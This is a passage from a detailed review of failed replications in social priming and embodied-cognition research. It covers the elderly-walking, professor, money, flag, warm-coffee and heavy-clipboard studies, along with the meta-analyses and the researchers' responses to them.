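| Faster walking | infrared | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

When experimenters expected slowness, the students who had read the old-age words walked more slowly, according to both the stopwatches and the infrared timing. When experimenters expected speed, the stopwatch times showed a difference but the infrared times did not. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words slowed people down only with support from something in the experimenter's manner. They did not think expectation alone explained the results, because the words did not make students walk faster when experimenters expected them to. They still described unconscious priming of behaviour as real, but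 not in the way psychologists usually assumed.

The second experiment is much weaker evidence than the first, though many retellings treat it as the explanation of the first. Only about 25 students met an experimenter who expected slowness, about a dozen per puzzle, and the test statistic implies a d of roughly 1.1. As in 1996, only a large difference could have reached significance. The first experiment's null result, with 120 people, does not depend on the second.

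### Bargh's replies

In March 2012 Bargh answered with a blog post, "Nothing in Their Heads", which called the Brussels researchers "incompetent or ill-informed". The science journalist Yong (2012) went through his objections in *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor*, with the help of psychologists who had commented on the post. Bargh later expressed regret about the tone of his post and took it down.

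Bargh's first point was that expectations could not have affected his own study, because the experimenter did not know its purpose and never saw which puzzle a student had. A different person had timed the walk. According to the 1996 article, however, the experimenter packed the puzzles himself, picked a packet at random for each student, and came back into the room when the student had finished. He therefore had a chance to learn what the puzzles contained, and Doyen and colleagues had found that a glance was enough to tell the two versions apart. Nobody can now establish what he saw. Even if Bargh was right, blinding would rule out only one alternative explanation of the 1996 result, and it would not explain why careful timing of 120 students had found no effect.

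He also argued that the Brussels team had used too many old-age words, one in each of the 30 sentences, so students might have noticed the theme and the effect might have disappeared. The 1996 article lists 28 old-age words for its own 30 sentences. Yong added that Bargh had advised in his own guide to priming methods that more primes make the expected behaviour more likely. The worry about awareness has a little more support, because students in Brussels who were shown four pictures picked the old person more often than chance. But the 1996 students were never asked such a searching question, and might have done the same.

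The objection about culture was more reasonable, because words about old age can slow people down only if they associate age with slowness, and Belgian students might not. Doyen and colleagues had asked 80 people which adjectives they associated with old age and used the most common answers to adapt the puzzle. This shows that the words fit the Belgians' idea of old age, but not that slowness was a strong part of it. Bargh and colleagues had also not checked whether their students thought of old people as slow, and had taken their words from earlier research on the stereotype.

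Bargh also made two factual errors. He said that the Brussels students had been told to "go straight down the hall when leaving", which would have drawn their attention to walking, but those words are not in the article. He said that the experimenter had timed the walk, but in the main experiment infrared sensors timed it.

His broadest argument was that "dozens if not hundreds" of conceptual replications outweighed one failure. But journals publish successes more readily than failures, which weakens that argument. Hal Pashler's group had already tried the walking experiment and failed, posting the result on a website for unpublished replications in 2011. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt and the Brussels one as failures. Matthew Lieberman, a psychologist who defended priming, mentioned that his laboratory had an unpublished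 failure too. The Brussels team ran another version to meet Bargh's criticisms, and it also failed.

### What a meta-analysis would have shown

Schimmack's 2026 post also includes a meta-analysis of the evidence available by 2012, covering 15 tests from 12 studies in eight articles. He used a selection model, which estimates from the results how much more often significant findings are published and corrects the average effect for this bias. The corrected effect was d = 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71.

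The studies were too few and too small to narrow it down further. Schimmack also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, of −0.10 to 1.03. A new experiment, however large, could have found almost nothing or a very big effect without contradicting the earlier work. The Brussels result, a d of about −0.07, falls just inside the range, so Bargh didn't need to assume that Doyen and colleagues were incompetent to explain the result.

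The meta-analysis is less helpful for deciding whether old-age words slow people down. Its best estimate is a moderate effect, but the confidence interval just includes zero. Its selection model also had only twelve studies, and such models need many to work well. Known failures such as Lieberman's were never published in a journal, and Schimmack expects that adding such studies would lower the average. The analysis also doesn't explain the 1996 results. If d were 0.42, two studies of 30 people each would both reach significance only about 4% of the time. Bargh and colleagues may have been lucky, or something peculiar to their procedure may have enlarged the effect. Schimmack wonders, for example, whether the word "Florida" made New Yorkers walk like relaxed Southerners.

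### Precognition, fraud and a letter

A single failed replication would not normally have caused such a row, but psychologists were already uneasy. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published experiments in a leading journal that seemed to show students sensing events before they happened. In some of them he ran priming backwards, so that the prime appeared after the person had already responded. Bem had analysed his data with the methods his colleagues used every day. Hans IJzerman, a social psychologist quoted by Chivers, remembered thinking, "If we can do this, we have a problem." Anyone who thought precognition impossible had to ask how many ordinary findings from those methods were also false.

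In the same year, Simmons and colleagues showed how easily researchers could get false positives, and the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel turned out to have been inventing data for years. Some of his fraudulent papers were about priming. The official investigation, published in 2012 as the Levelt report, also criticised research standards in social psychology generally, which brought a rebuke from the European Association of Social Psychology. Sherman and Rivers complain that people began to confuse fraud with failure to replicate, and the two are indeed different. Stapel's case mattered to the wider argument mainly because his invented results had looked normal beside those of other researchers.

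Kahneman had just published *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in which he wrote of the priming studies that "disbelief is not an option". On 26 September 2012 he emailed priming researchers. In the letter, reproduced in Decision Science News' *Kahneman on the storm of doubts surrounding social priming research*, he warned of "a train wreck looming" and described their field as the "poster child" for doubts about psychology. He worried most about young researchers looking for jobs. He still called himself "a general believer" and shared Bargh's suspicion that newcomers might lack the skill to produce such subtle effects, though Replicability-Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017) presents the letter as Kahneman distancing himself from Bargh's work.

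Kahneman proposed that five established laboratories each choose a recent priming effect that they trusted. Laboratory B would repeat A's experiment, C would repeat B's, and so on round the circle. Each laboratory would send someone to watch the original procedure, and the original team would send someone to check the copy. The laboratories would test enough people, record everything on video and promise to publish whatever they found. He thought that four successes out of five would rehabilitate the field at once and show that outsiders' failures meant little.

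The proposed test was fair, because the researchers could choose their strongest effects and supervise the work themselves. It would not have needed a very large sample either. With a true d of 0.40, 400 participants would have been enough to detect the effect about 98% of the time. Yong's *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* quotes Norbert Schwarz, who had developed the mood-as-information theory, as saying that no evidence showed priming to be less replicable than other research. Schwarz said he would join if the scheme were not "merely directed at one single area of research". The laboratories never set up the scheme. When a journalist asked Bargh why he didn't run the walking study again with better safeguards, he said he would not ask graduate students worried about jobs to work on something so stigmatised, and that nobody would believe him anyway.

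### Kahneman's concession

Schimmack, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan examined the priming chapter of Kahneman's book in a February 2017 post on Schimmack's blog. Retraction Watch's *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies* summarises their method. They took the 31 studies in 12 of the articles Kahneman had cited and estimated each study's power from its published result. The median power was 57%, so a little over half of the studies should have succeeded, but all 31 had. Their "R-index" is the median power minus the excess of the success rate over that power, which gives 57 − 43 = 14. They regard any score under 50 as a warning, and 11 of the 12 articles scored below that.

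If every study had a 57% chance of success, the chance that all 31 would succeed would be 0.57³¹, or about one in 37 million. The true power was probably lower, because the published effects were inflated. Researchers must have left failed studies unpublished, analysed their data flexibly, or both.

Kahneman replied in the comments on 14 February, and later confirmed to Retraction Watch that he had written the reply. "I placed too much faith in underpowered studies," Kahneman (2017) wrote, and he admitted the irony, given that his first article with Tversky had been about researchers who trust small samples. He had known that the priming studies were small and their effects perhaps implausibly large, but was convinced because so many laboratories agreed. He now saw that this agreement should have warned him, because some weak studies should fail even when the effect is real. He also said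 he had hoped that priming researchers would answer the doubts with stronger evidence, "but this did not happen".

He still believed that primes could affect actions, because semantic priming is real, people can process things they do not consciously see, and thinking of an action can prepare a person to perform it. That is a reasonable argument that some effect may exist, but it does not show whether the effect is big enough to measure in a corridor. He had changed his mind about the size, writing that such effects "cannot be as large and as robust as my chapter suggested". He wrote that he was still attached to every study he had cited and would be happy to see each of them replicated in a large sample.

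## 1998 to 2023: professors, money and flags as primes in large trials

Before Kahneman's concession in 2017, psychologists had tested several well-known primes on large samples. These primes' effects were easier to test than effects on walking speed, because a computer could present the prime and record the answers, and dozens of laboratories could run the same program.

### Professors and hooligans

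In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people did better on a trivia test after thinking about professors for a few minutes, and worse after thinking about football hooligans. As Shanks, Newell and colleagues (2013) describe in *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, participants imagined a typical professor or hooligan, listed his behaviour, lifestyle and appearance, and then took a multiple-choice test that the experimenters presented as unrelated. In the best-known experiment, people given the intelligent prime got 55.6% of the questions right, compared with 42.5% for those given the stupid prime.

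The prime couldn't teach people new facts, so it could only have helped them make better use of what they knew. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg suggested that it led them to choose better strategies, concentrate harder or feel more confident. The effects in the 1998 experiments were very large for such an indirect influence, with d ranging from 0.83 to 1.35 and roughly 10 to 32 people per group.

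Later researchers added conditions that reversed the effect, as they had with the old-age words. Thinking about Albert Einstein, for example, supposedly made people do worse, because they compared themselves with him. Another article, which the journal later retracted, reported that thinking about a clever person helped or hurt depending on whether that person belonged to one's own university.

Shanks and colleagues ran nine experiments with 475 people and never found the effect. The largest was a close copy of the original with 50 people per group. The professor group got 40.5% right and the hooligan group 39.6% (d = 0.11). In another experiment, participants first watched an eight-minute film about cosmologists or hooligans, which should have strengthened the prime. In a third, the researchers told people how the prime should affect their scores, in case participants in earlier studies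 had guessed this and acted accordingly. The scores still did not move in that direction.

To check whether the test was sensitive enough to detect an improvement, Shanks and colleagues paid some people 20 pence for each correct answer, which raised scores from 38.6% to 44.5% (d = 0.63). This is weaker evidence of sensitivity than it seems, because each group had only 20 people and the gain was significant only on a one-tailed test. In the same experiment the professor group beat the hooligan group by 4.3 points, which was not significant but was not much smaller than the 5.9-point gain from payment.

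Combining the experiments, they calculated a Bayes factor of 12.1, meaning that the data were about 12 times as probable if the prime did nothing as if it had some effect. Someone who initially thought professor priming was ten times more likely to be real than not should have ended up slightly doubting it. The figure depends on which effect sizes the researchers treat as plausible, and it is weaker evidence against a small effect than against the large ones in the published studies.

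Dijksterhuis then volunteered to help design a much bigger test. He, van Knippenberg and a colleague first reran the study twice and found gaps of only 2 to 3 points. Men showed the effect (9.3 and 7.6 points) but women did not, although the two studies included only 37 and 59 men. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) based another *Registered Replication Report* on this work. Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or hooligan, then answered 30 trivia questions. The computer assigned the prime, so the experimenters did not know which one each student had received.

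Forty laboratories collected data, and 23 of them recruited enough men and women to meet the preregistered criteria. Among their 4,493 participants, the professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one twenty-fifth of a question. The gap was no larger for men than for women. Only two laboratories found a significant difference, both in the direction opposite to the prediction. With all 40 laboratories included, the gap was −0.02 points.

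Almost two thirds of the students said afterwards that the writing task and the quiz might be connected. When O'Donnell and colleagues excluded everyone who suspected a connection or thought the writing had affected their score, they found some support for the effect, with the professor group ahead by 2.3 points (0.8 to 3.9). But the exclusions left 39% of those who had written about hooligans and only 29% of those who had written about professors, so the groups were no longer randomly matched and the gap may reflect who was left. A similar analysis of all 40 laboratories, excluding only students who suspected a connection, gave a lead of 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

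### Banknotes and flags

Research on money as a prime began with Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode in 2006. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) summarises the idea that money lets people reach their goals without help, so a reminder of it makes them feel self-sufficient. They should then be less willing to help others and more inclined to work alone.

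Eugene Caruso, Vohs and others extended this to politics in 2013. Participants answered questions about themselves on a screen with a faint picture of $100 bills in the background, or a blurred version of the same picture. They then completed an eight-question scale of "system justification", which measures how fair people think existing social arrangements are. Those who saw the clear picture scored higher.

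In a 2011 study by Travis Carter, Melissa Ferguson and Ran Hassin, Americans looked at four photographs and guessed the time of day each was taken. For half of them, two of the photographs included an American flag. Those who saw the flags gave more conservative answers to questions on issues such as abortion and gun control.

Many Labs included both experiments and also tested the quotation attributed to Washington or bin Laden. Klein and colleagues obtained the original materials from the researchers. The table shows the results of both experiments alongside those of the 2018 trivia test.

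| Prime | What it was supposed to change | Original result | Large test | People in large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or hooligan | trivia score | 13 points | 0.14 points | 4,493 |
| American flag | conservative opinions | d = 0.50 | d = 0.03 | 4,896 (US only) |
| Banknotes | system justification | d = 0.80 | d = −0.02 | 6,333 |

The original results were fragile. The 95% interval ran from d = 0.01 to 0.99 for the flag effect and from 0.05 to 1.54 for the banknote effect. Intervals that wide imply total samples of only about 65 and 30 people. The much narrower Many Labs intervals exclude effects above about d = 0.1, even at the 99% level.

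Participants in Many Labs did a dozen short experiments in one sitting, so earlier tasks might have masked the effect of a subtle prime. Klein and colleagues therefore separately analysed people who had done the flag or banknote task first, and again found no effect. The original flag researchers had also suggested that the effect might depend on how strongly people identified as American, or on whether they thought of the typical American as conservative, but neither made an appreciable difference. For both primes, the results varied between samples no more than chance would produce, which is evidence against an effect that is strong in some places and absent in others.

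### Counting the money studies

Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015) also found that reminders of money did not make people more supportive of the existing system. Vohs replied the same year that theory made no clear prediction, because money might increase support by bringing the economic system to mind, or reduce it by making people feel self-sufficient and less in need of the system. If so, theory did not predict the result Caruso and colleagues got in 2013, and Vohs's argument counts against that finding as much as against the failures to replicate it.

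Vohs also listed 63 experiments that supported money priming and counted another 102. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016) objected in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* that a count of successes is weak evidence when journals prefer to publish them. According to Lodder and colleagues' account of the exchange, 85% of the results Vohs tabulated were significant, although the studies' estimated power was only 70%.

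Caruso then retested money priming himself, which few of the researchers behind famous primes have done on this scale. In *Show Me the Money*, Caruso, Shapira and Landy (2017) ran three preregistered experiments with 4,649 people. They tested five ways of reminding people of money, and measured outcomes that included how wealthy and self-sufficient people felt and how long they persisted at a task. None of the reminders had a consistent effect.

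Lodder and colleagues gathered 246 money-priming experiments, about 100 of them unpublished. The average effect was g = 0.31, where g is d with a small correction for sample size. The published experiments averaged 0.42 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The 47 preregistered experiments averaged 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.05. Among the experiments that were not preregistered, smaller studies found larger effects, the usual sign of selection.

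The comparison is complicated by differences in what the experiments measured. Of the 47 preregistered experiments, 38 measured system justification and only one measured behaviour. Elsewhere in the collection, experiments on behaviour found much larger effects (0.67) than experiments on opinions and feelings (0.24). The largest effects came from laboratory studies in which people handled money. After correction for publication bias, the estimate for these studies was still 0.77, though with a wide interval, from 0.08 to 1.46. There is therefore very strong evidence against a link between banknotes and support for the existing system, but the original claim that money makes people less helpful has had hardly any preregistered tests. The evidence for that claim comes from the kind of studies that failed to replicate elsewhere.

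### The case from the whole literature

Albarracín and Dai (2021), in *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts*, argued that critics were generalising from failures to replicate a few underpowered studies from the 2000s. In a 2016 meta-analysis of the wider literature, Evan Weingarten, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues had reported that priming people with words about actions or goals changed their behaviour by an average of d = 0.35, based on 352 effects from 133 studies.

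*Priming Behavior* (2023), by Dai, Yang, Albarracín and colleagues, combined 862 measured effects from 351 studies. The primes included money, God and national flags as well as words like "achieve". The average effect was d = 0.37 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.40), and it was about the same whether or not the prime named an action. The team concluded that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon" that survives correction for publication bias.

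How well it survives depends on the correction. The estimates below all come from their own article.

| Correction | Estimated d |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| Extrapolating to an ideally precise study along a curve | 0.29 |
| Assuming journals strongly prefer significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Extrapolating to an ideally precise study along a straight line | 0.15 |
| Assuming significant results are 10,000 times likelier to appear than others | 0.14 |
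| Assuming journals strongly prefer significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |

Dai and colleagues thought the last assumption unsuitable because their data included negative effects as well as positive ones. This is not a strong reason, because negative results can get into a meta-analysis through dissertations, or as minor results in articles about something else, even if they are harder to publish than positive ones. But priming researchers did publish surprising reversals, such as the Einstein effect, so the truth may lie between the two assumptions. The method that gives 0.03 also treats several results from the same study as independent, which they are not. The range from 0.03 to 0.29 mostly reflects different assumptions about the missing studies.

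Critics quote the average that Dai and colleagues calculated separately for preregistered studies. The 13 preregistered effects averaged d = 0.02, while the other 843 averaged 0.37. Dai and colleagues called this result "not decisive, if informative at all", because there were few preregistered effects and most came from replications. They argued that replicators make choices too, and that a failed replication may now be easier to publish than a successful one.

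Although there are only thirteen effects, their 95% interval, −0.20 to 0.24, excludes the average of the other studies. It still allows for a small effect. It is reasonable to suggest that journals favour failed replications in general, but this does not apply to a project like the 2018 trivia test, whose organisers had committed to reporting every laboratory's result. That test is probably not among the thirteen, because it compared two primes and Dai and colleagues required a neutral control group.

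### How one set of data supports both sides

This is partly because the thirteen preregistered effects are only 1.5% of the total, so they could average zero, or even −0.5, and barely change the overall figure. The average of 0.37 reflects the 843 effects that were not preregistered, which are the ones in dispute.

Those effects could average 0.37 even if no prime worked. If each study has 20 people per group, it must measure a d of at least 0.64 to reach significance, and the studies that do so in the predicted direction will average about 0.75. If half of the effects in a meta-analysis come from such studies, and the other half come from studies included regardless of their results, which average zero, the overall average is about 0.37.

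This shows only that the figure is possible. Chance alone would produce a significant result in the predicted direction in one study out of 40, so filling half of the collection with such results would take about 17,000 attempts, which makes publication bias by itself hard to believe as an explanation. But if researchers took all four of the liberties that Simmons and colleagues simulated, they would need only about three attempts for each significant result. Some mixture of p-hacking, unpublished failures and a few real effects seems the most likely source of the 0.37, but the proportions can't be worked out from the average.

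The other possibility is that the preregistered studies tested different primes. People who preregister a replication often choose a finding they doubt, so their failures might not be good evidence about other primes. Dai and colleagues' data are easily compatible with this, because the effects varied widely. They estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4. If these effects follow a bell curve around 0.37, nearly one prime in five has the opposite of the expected effect. The average therefore does not predict what any particular prime will do, and it is not evidence that the flag or professor primes work.

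Schimmack criticises the meta-analyses more directly. In *Priming* (2026), on Replication Index, he complains that defenders now rely on them instead of showing in large preregistered experiments that the classic primes work. In another 2026 post on the site, he says that Dai and colleagues reported that the preregistered studies failed, then used the old literature to reassure readers.

He bases the argument on z-curve, a method that uses the strength of the significant results to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran would have been significant. From this "discovery rate" one can calculate the largest possible share of significant findings that are false:

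maximum false share = (1 ÷ discovery rate − 1) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95).

Sotola's 2022 analysis of the studies in the 2016 meta-analysis put the discovery rate at 5.9%, barely above the 5% expected if none of the effects existed. At that rate, up to 84% of the findings could be false. Schimmack's analysis of the 2023 collection, for which he used ChatGPT to extract the test results and pick out the important ones, put the rate at 25%, with a lower limit of 10%. By the formula, at most about 16% of the significant findings would be false, or nearly half at the lower limit. This estimate is much more favourable to priming than his commentary, which likens the field to an addiction. He accepts that some of the effects may be real but complains that nobody can say which.

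Repeating the same experiment avoids most of these difficulties, because the prime and the outcome stay the same and only the safeguards change. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings, which also addresses the objection that critics had looked at only a handful. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of the replications. Independent teams ran 52 of them, and none of those 52 produced a significant effect in the original direction. Their average effect was d = 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

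The other 18 replications had at least one of the original researchers on the team. Twelve succeeded, and the average effect was d = 0.40. The original researchers may know how to produce the effect, or they may have analysed their data with the same flexibility as before. Dijksterhuis helped with the 2018 protocol, but the professor-priming effect still did not replicate.

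## 2008 to 2022: warm cups, heavy clipboards and posed smiles

From 2008 onwards, several social psychologists reported that physical sensations such as warmth and weight affect judgements of things that have no temperature or weight, such as a stranger's character or a job applicant's merits. This idea is known as embodiment. A hot drink or a heavy load is harder to miss than a few minutes' thought about professors or a faint picture of banknotes.

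English speakers call a friendly person warm, a serious matter weighty and a dubious offer fishy. Hauser and Schwarz (2021), in *Situated Embodiment*, review several theories on which these phrases are more than figures of speech. According to one, people learn to understand abstract ideas through concrete ones because abstract ideas are hard to grasp. According to others, the brain builds abstract ideas on the circuits it already uses for sensation. A baby held by a parent feels body heat and affection together, and heavy objects take more effort and planning to handle than light ones. If such pairings leave a lasting link, a hot cup should bring friendliness to mind, and a person who doesn't notice why may see friendliness in whoever they are judging. Bargh, Williams and colleagues claimed that physical experiences alone are enough to do this "without the individual's awareness".

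The theories are loose because they let one sensation stand for many things. Published experiments have linked heaviness to importance, guilt, secrets and forgiveness, and height to goodness, power and reason. With so many metaphors available, a researcher can find one to fit many results.

### Hot coffee and heat pads

Lawrence Williams and John Bargh, whose walking study had made behavioural priming famous, published the best-known experiments in 2008. In the first, 41 students briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee on their way to the laboratory. The colleague who escorted them did not know what the experiment was about, according to Yong's *Warm hands, warm heart* (2008). The students then read Asch's 1946 list of traits describing a person, with "warm" and "cold" left out. Those who had held hot coffee rated the person as more generous and caring. The effect was sizeable (d = 0.65)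 but only just significant (p = .05).

In the second experiment, people evaluated a hot or cold therapeutic pack as if for a product survey. They then chose a drink or an ice-cream voucher as their reward, one described as a treat for themselves and the other as a gift for a friend. After the cold pack 75% chose the treat for themselves, compared with 46% after the hot one. Nearly all of this difference came from the participants who were offered the ice cream as the treat for themselves, of whom 93% chose it after the cold pack and 50% after the hot one. When the drink was the treat for themselves, the figures were 50% and 43%. Each of these four subgroup percentages is based on about a dozen people.

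Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2014), in *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"*, repeated the heat-pad experiment with 861 people at three sites, following a preregistered plan. Each participant opened one of two boxes, following instructions in a booklet, so the researchers did not know who had the hot pack. In the original experiment, the researcher interacted with participants as they received the packs and could have given them cues.

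| Where | People analysed | Chose the treat for themselves after a hot pack | After a cold pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2008 | 50 | 46% | 75% |
| Kenyon College, Ohio | 294 | 51% | 40% |
| Michigan State University | 237 | 53% | 52% |
| University of Manchester | 282 | 67% | 61% |

At every site, people who had held the hot pack were, if anything, more selfish. The odds of a selfish choice after the cold pack, divided by the odds after the hot one, were 0.77 for the three sites together (95% interval 0.58 to 1.02), compared with 3.52 (1.06 to 11.73) in the original study. Because of a printing error in Manchester, the selfish option was always fruit juice for people with hot packs and a smoothie for people with cold ones. If people there preferred juice, that would have distorted the result, but the other two sites did not have this error.

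Some summaries, including Ay Arat and Surendran's *Hot Coffee Effect*, wrongly report that this project repeated the coffee experiment. Chabris, Heck and colleagues did repeat it, with 128 people, in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2019), along with the heat-pad experiment, with 177. They tested people outside the laboratory, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which condition was which. The original correlations were .28 and .31, and the new ones were −.03 and .02. The new 95% intervals run up to about .14 and .17, which excludes the published effects but is still compatible with a d of up to about 0.3.

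### The defence of warmth

Williams (2014), in *Improving Psychological Science Requires Theory, Data, and Caution*, called the three-site replication competent and probably better than his own study, but he thought it had to be weighed against conceptual replications. In one, people who held a warm pack felt closer to their friends and family, and the warm pack and affectionate messages activated the same brain regions. In another, children in a warm room gave away more stickers than children in a cold one, but only if they were securely attached, meaning confident of their parents' care. Williams thought this fitted the theory, because insecure children would have had less chance to learn that bodily warmth goes with affection.

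In a reply printed with Williams's article, the replicators pointed out that the supporting studies averaged 38 participants, while a study needs about 176 for 80% power to detect an effect of ordinary size for social psychology (d = 0.43). They answered the appeal to theory by arguing that if the theory clearly predicts that hot packs make people generous, three large failed replications count against it.

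The replicators have the stronger case. Shared brain activity does not show that holding a hot object changes a judgement about someone else. Individual differences are not a good defence of the original result either. Roughly 60% of children in Western samples are securely attached, so a d of 0.65 confined to securely attached people would still be about 0.4 in a mixed sample, which the three-site study could hardly have missed. At least one of the studies that Williams cited has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Warmer Hearts, Warmer Rooms* reports that Many Labs 3, a later project similar to Many Labs, found no sign of its effect.

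Supporters have since proposed other limits. Citron and Goldberg (2014), in *Social context and temperature affect perception of kindness*, reported that hot coffee made a person seem kinder only in a neutral social context, not when the person had behaved badly. This is plausible, but the 2008 description was neutral, so the limit does not explain why replications of that experiment failed.

Koppang, Harem and colleagues (2024), in *Physical and social warmth*, also tested whether the effect depends on participants' personality or on whether they know about the 2008 study. They gave 127 students in California and Norway hot tea or iced water to hold, then had half of them read the original paper's abstract. The cup had no overall effect, and neither personality nor knowledge of the study made a detectable difference. The hot and cold groups differed by about half a point in California and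 by a little in the opposite direction in Norway, which looks like noise. Koppang and colleagues called their results inconclusive because the sample was so small, but they thought there was probably no effect.

Bargh had also argued that lonely people use physical warmth as a substitute for company, and he and Idit Shalev had reported that lonely people take more warm baths and showers. Shalev and Bargh (2015), in *On the association between loneliness and physical warmth-seeking through bathing*, accepted that a much larger study had found a far weaker link, but reported significant correlations in new samples from India, Israel and North America. Even a reliable correlation would not show that warmth affects judgement, because lonely people may have more time for baths.

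The most interesting narrower claim comes from a field experiment in *Interactive Effects of Tactile Warmth and Ambient Temperature*, which found that people wanted company more on cold days and that touching something warm removed the difference. The experimenters controlled what people touched but not the weather, the same weakness as in the telephone study of life satisfaction. Wanting company when cold is also different from thinking a stranger kind because one's hands are warm, an effect for which there is now no good evidence.

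### Clipboards, puzzles and hard chairs

Jostmann, Lakens and Schubert (2009), in *Weight as an Embodiment of Importance*, had people answer questions while holding a heavy or a light clipboard. Those with heavy clipboards put a higher value on foreign currencies and thought it more important that students have a say in decisions that affected them. In two further experiments, people with heavy clipboards answered related questions more consistently and distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments, as if they were thinking harder.

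Joshua Ackerman, Christopher Nocera and Bargh extended the idea to touch in general in 2010. The abstract, which Bownds (2010) reposted on his blog, describes six experiments. Passers-by who read a CV on a heavy clipboard thought the candidate better and more serious about the job. People who had handled a rough puzzle thought a social exchange had gone less smoothly, and people in hard chairs conceded less when haggling over the price of a car. Nocera told Medical Xpress (2010) that handshakes and kisses on the cheek might have "critical influences" on people's dealings with one another, which is a broad conclusion to draw from experiments with objects.

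Rabelo, Keller and colleagues (2015), in *No Effect of Weight on Judgments of Importance in the Moral Domain*, calculated effect sizes for two of Ackerman's experiments. The CV experiment, with 54 people, had a d of 0.54 with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 1.09. The experiment on public spending, with 43 people, had a d of 0.56, and its interval included zero. In their own experiments in Brazil, where Portuguese has the same weight metaphors as English, holding a heavy clipboard did not make people judge wrongdoing more harshly or think it more important to help a classmate. When they adapted the CV and spending experiments for 100 passers-by, people with heavy clipboards rated the candidate slightly lower than people with light ones did (4.77 against 5.07 out of 7) and gave important causes almost the same funding.

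Rabelo and colleagues also combined 25 published effects of weight and found an average d of 0.57. The p value was between .01 and .05 in 19 of the 25 studies and below .01 in only three. The studies had about 65 people each on average, so if the true effect had been 0.57, about ten of them should have had p values below .01.

The 25 estimates were also too similar. Even if every study had measured the same true effect, chance alone should have produced about five times as much variance in the results. Studies that only just reach significance would produce this pattern, because studies of the same size must then find effects of nearly the same size. The correction for publication bias that Rabelo and colleagues used gave a negative estimate, which can happen when researchers try several analyses until one works.

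In a project that repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) planned to test a second group of people only if the first had not shown the effect. According to FORRT's *Incidental Haptic Sensations Influence Social Judgments and Decisions*, Ackerman's study succeeded with the first group, so under the plan the project would have counted it as a success. But the team tested the second group by mistake, and the combined data no longer showed the effect.

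In Amsterdam, Titia Beek and colleagues repeated the CV experiment with 117 people who held the clipboard standing up, as the passers-by had. They report in *Incidental Haptic Sensations May Not Influence Social Judgments* (2018) that people with the heavy clipboard rated the candidate 5.92 out of 7, and those with the light one 6.10. These figures give a 95% interval for d of about −0.64 to 0.09. The data were 16 times as probable if weight had no effect as if it raised the ratings. The evidence against an effect on ratings of the candidate's serious interest in the job was weaker, at about 6 to 1.

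The same participants also did a semantic priming task, which showed a clear effect. Poor motivation or careless procedure therefore can't easily explain the failure to replicate the clipboard effect, although semantic priming is much easier to detect.

Beek's team included Nils Jostmann, the first author of the 2009 study. Jostmann and his colleagues had already discussed attempts to repeat their work in an interview on Zwaan's psychology blog (2013), and Zwaan found their answers "remarkably open and self-critical". By the time of Beek's article, five of the six attempts listed on a website for unpublished replications had failed, including one by Jostmann himself. The largest test, part of Many Labs 3, had 2,285 participants, whose ratings of how important it was to listen to students averaged 6.16 with a heavy clipboard and 6.14 with a light one (d = 0.03; FORRT, *Weight as an Embodiment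 of Importance*). In 2016 Jostmann, Schubert and Lakens conceded, more plainly than most researchers in this field have, that there was "actually no reliable evidence for the effect".

### When a heavy book is just a heavy book

Hauser and Schwarz still defend a narrower claim. They handed students a novel, either an ordinary 420-gram copy or one with hidden weights that brought it to 645 grams, and asked how interesting, valuable and influential it was. In their first study, with 157 people, the heavier copy seemed more important to those who answered while holding it (d = 0.64), but the extra weight made no reliable difference to those who answered after giving the book back (d = −0.28).

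The second study, with 90 people, tested whether the feeling of weight had faded. Some students heard at the start that the study was about the book's importance, and weight seemed to matter for them even after they had returned the book. Others heard that it was about graphic design, and weight mattered for them only if they answered while holding the book. Hauser and Schwarz concluded that weight matters only if a person has importance in mind when they feel it.

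The second study had eight groups of about 11 people each. Answers to its three questions were only weakly related (a reliability of .29, when researchers usually want at least .7), and data collection ended early because Hauser changed jobs. The key comparison (p = .029) is therefore fragile.

The narrower claim also fails to explain the clipboard results. People in Many Labs 3 and in Amsterdam rated importance or judged a candidate while holding the clipboard, the situation in which Hauser and Schwarz expect weight to have an effect. Zestcott, Stone and Landau (2017) reported in *The Role of Conscious Attention in How Weight Serves as an Embodiment of Importance* that the effect vanishes when people attend to the weight. But only seven people in Amsterdam noticed that the clipboards' weights differed, and leaving them out did not change the result.

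A more promising difference is that people were judging the novel itself. A book's weight may be evidence of how well it is made, and a student who values a heavier copy more could be responding to that evidence. A clipboard's weight is not evidence about a job applicant. If the book effect holds up in larger samples, it may be closer to the halo effect than to an effect of metaphor.

### Clean hands and bitter drinks

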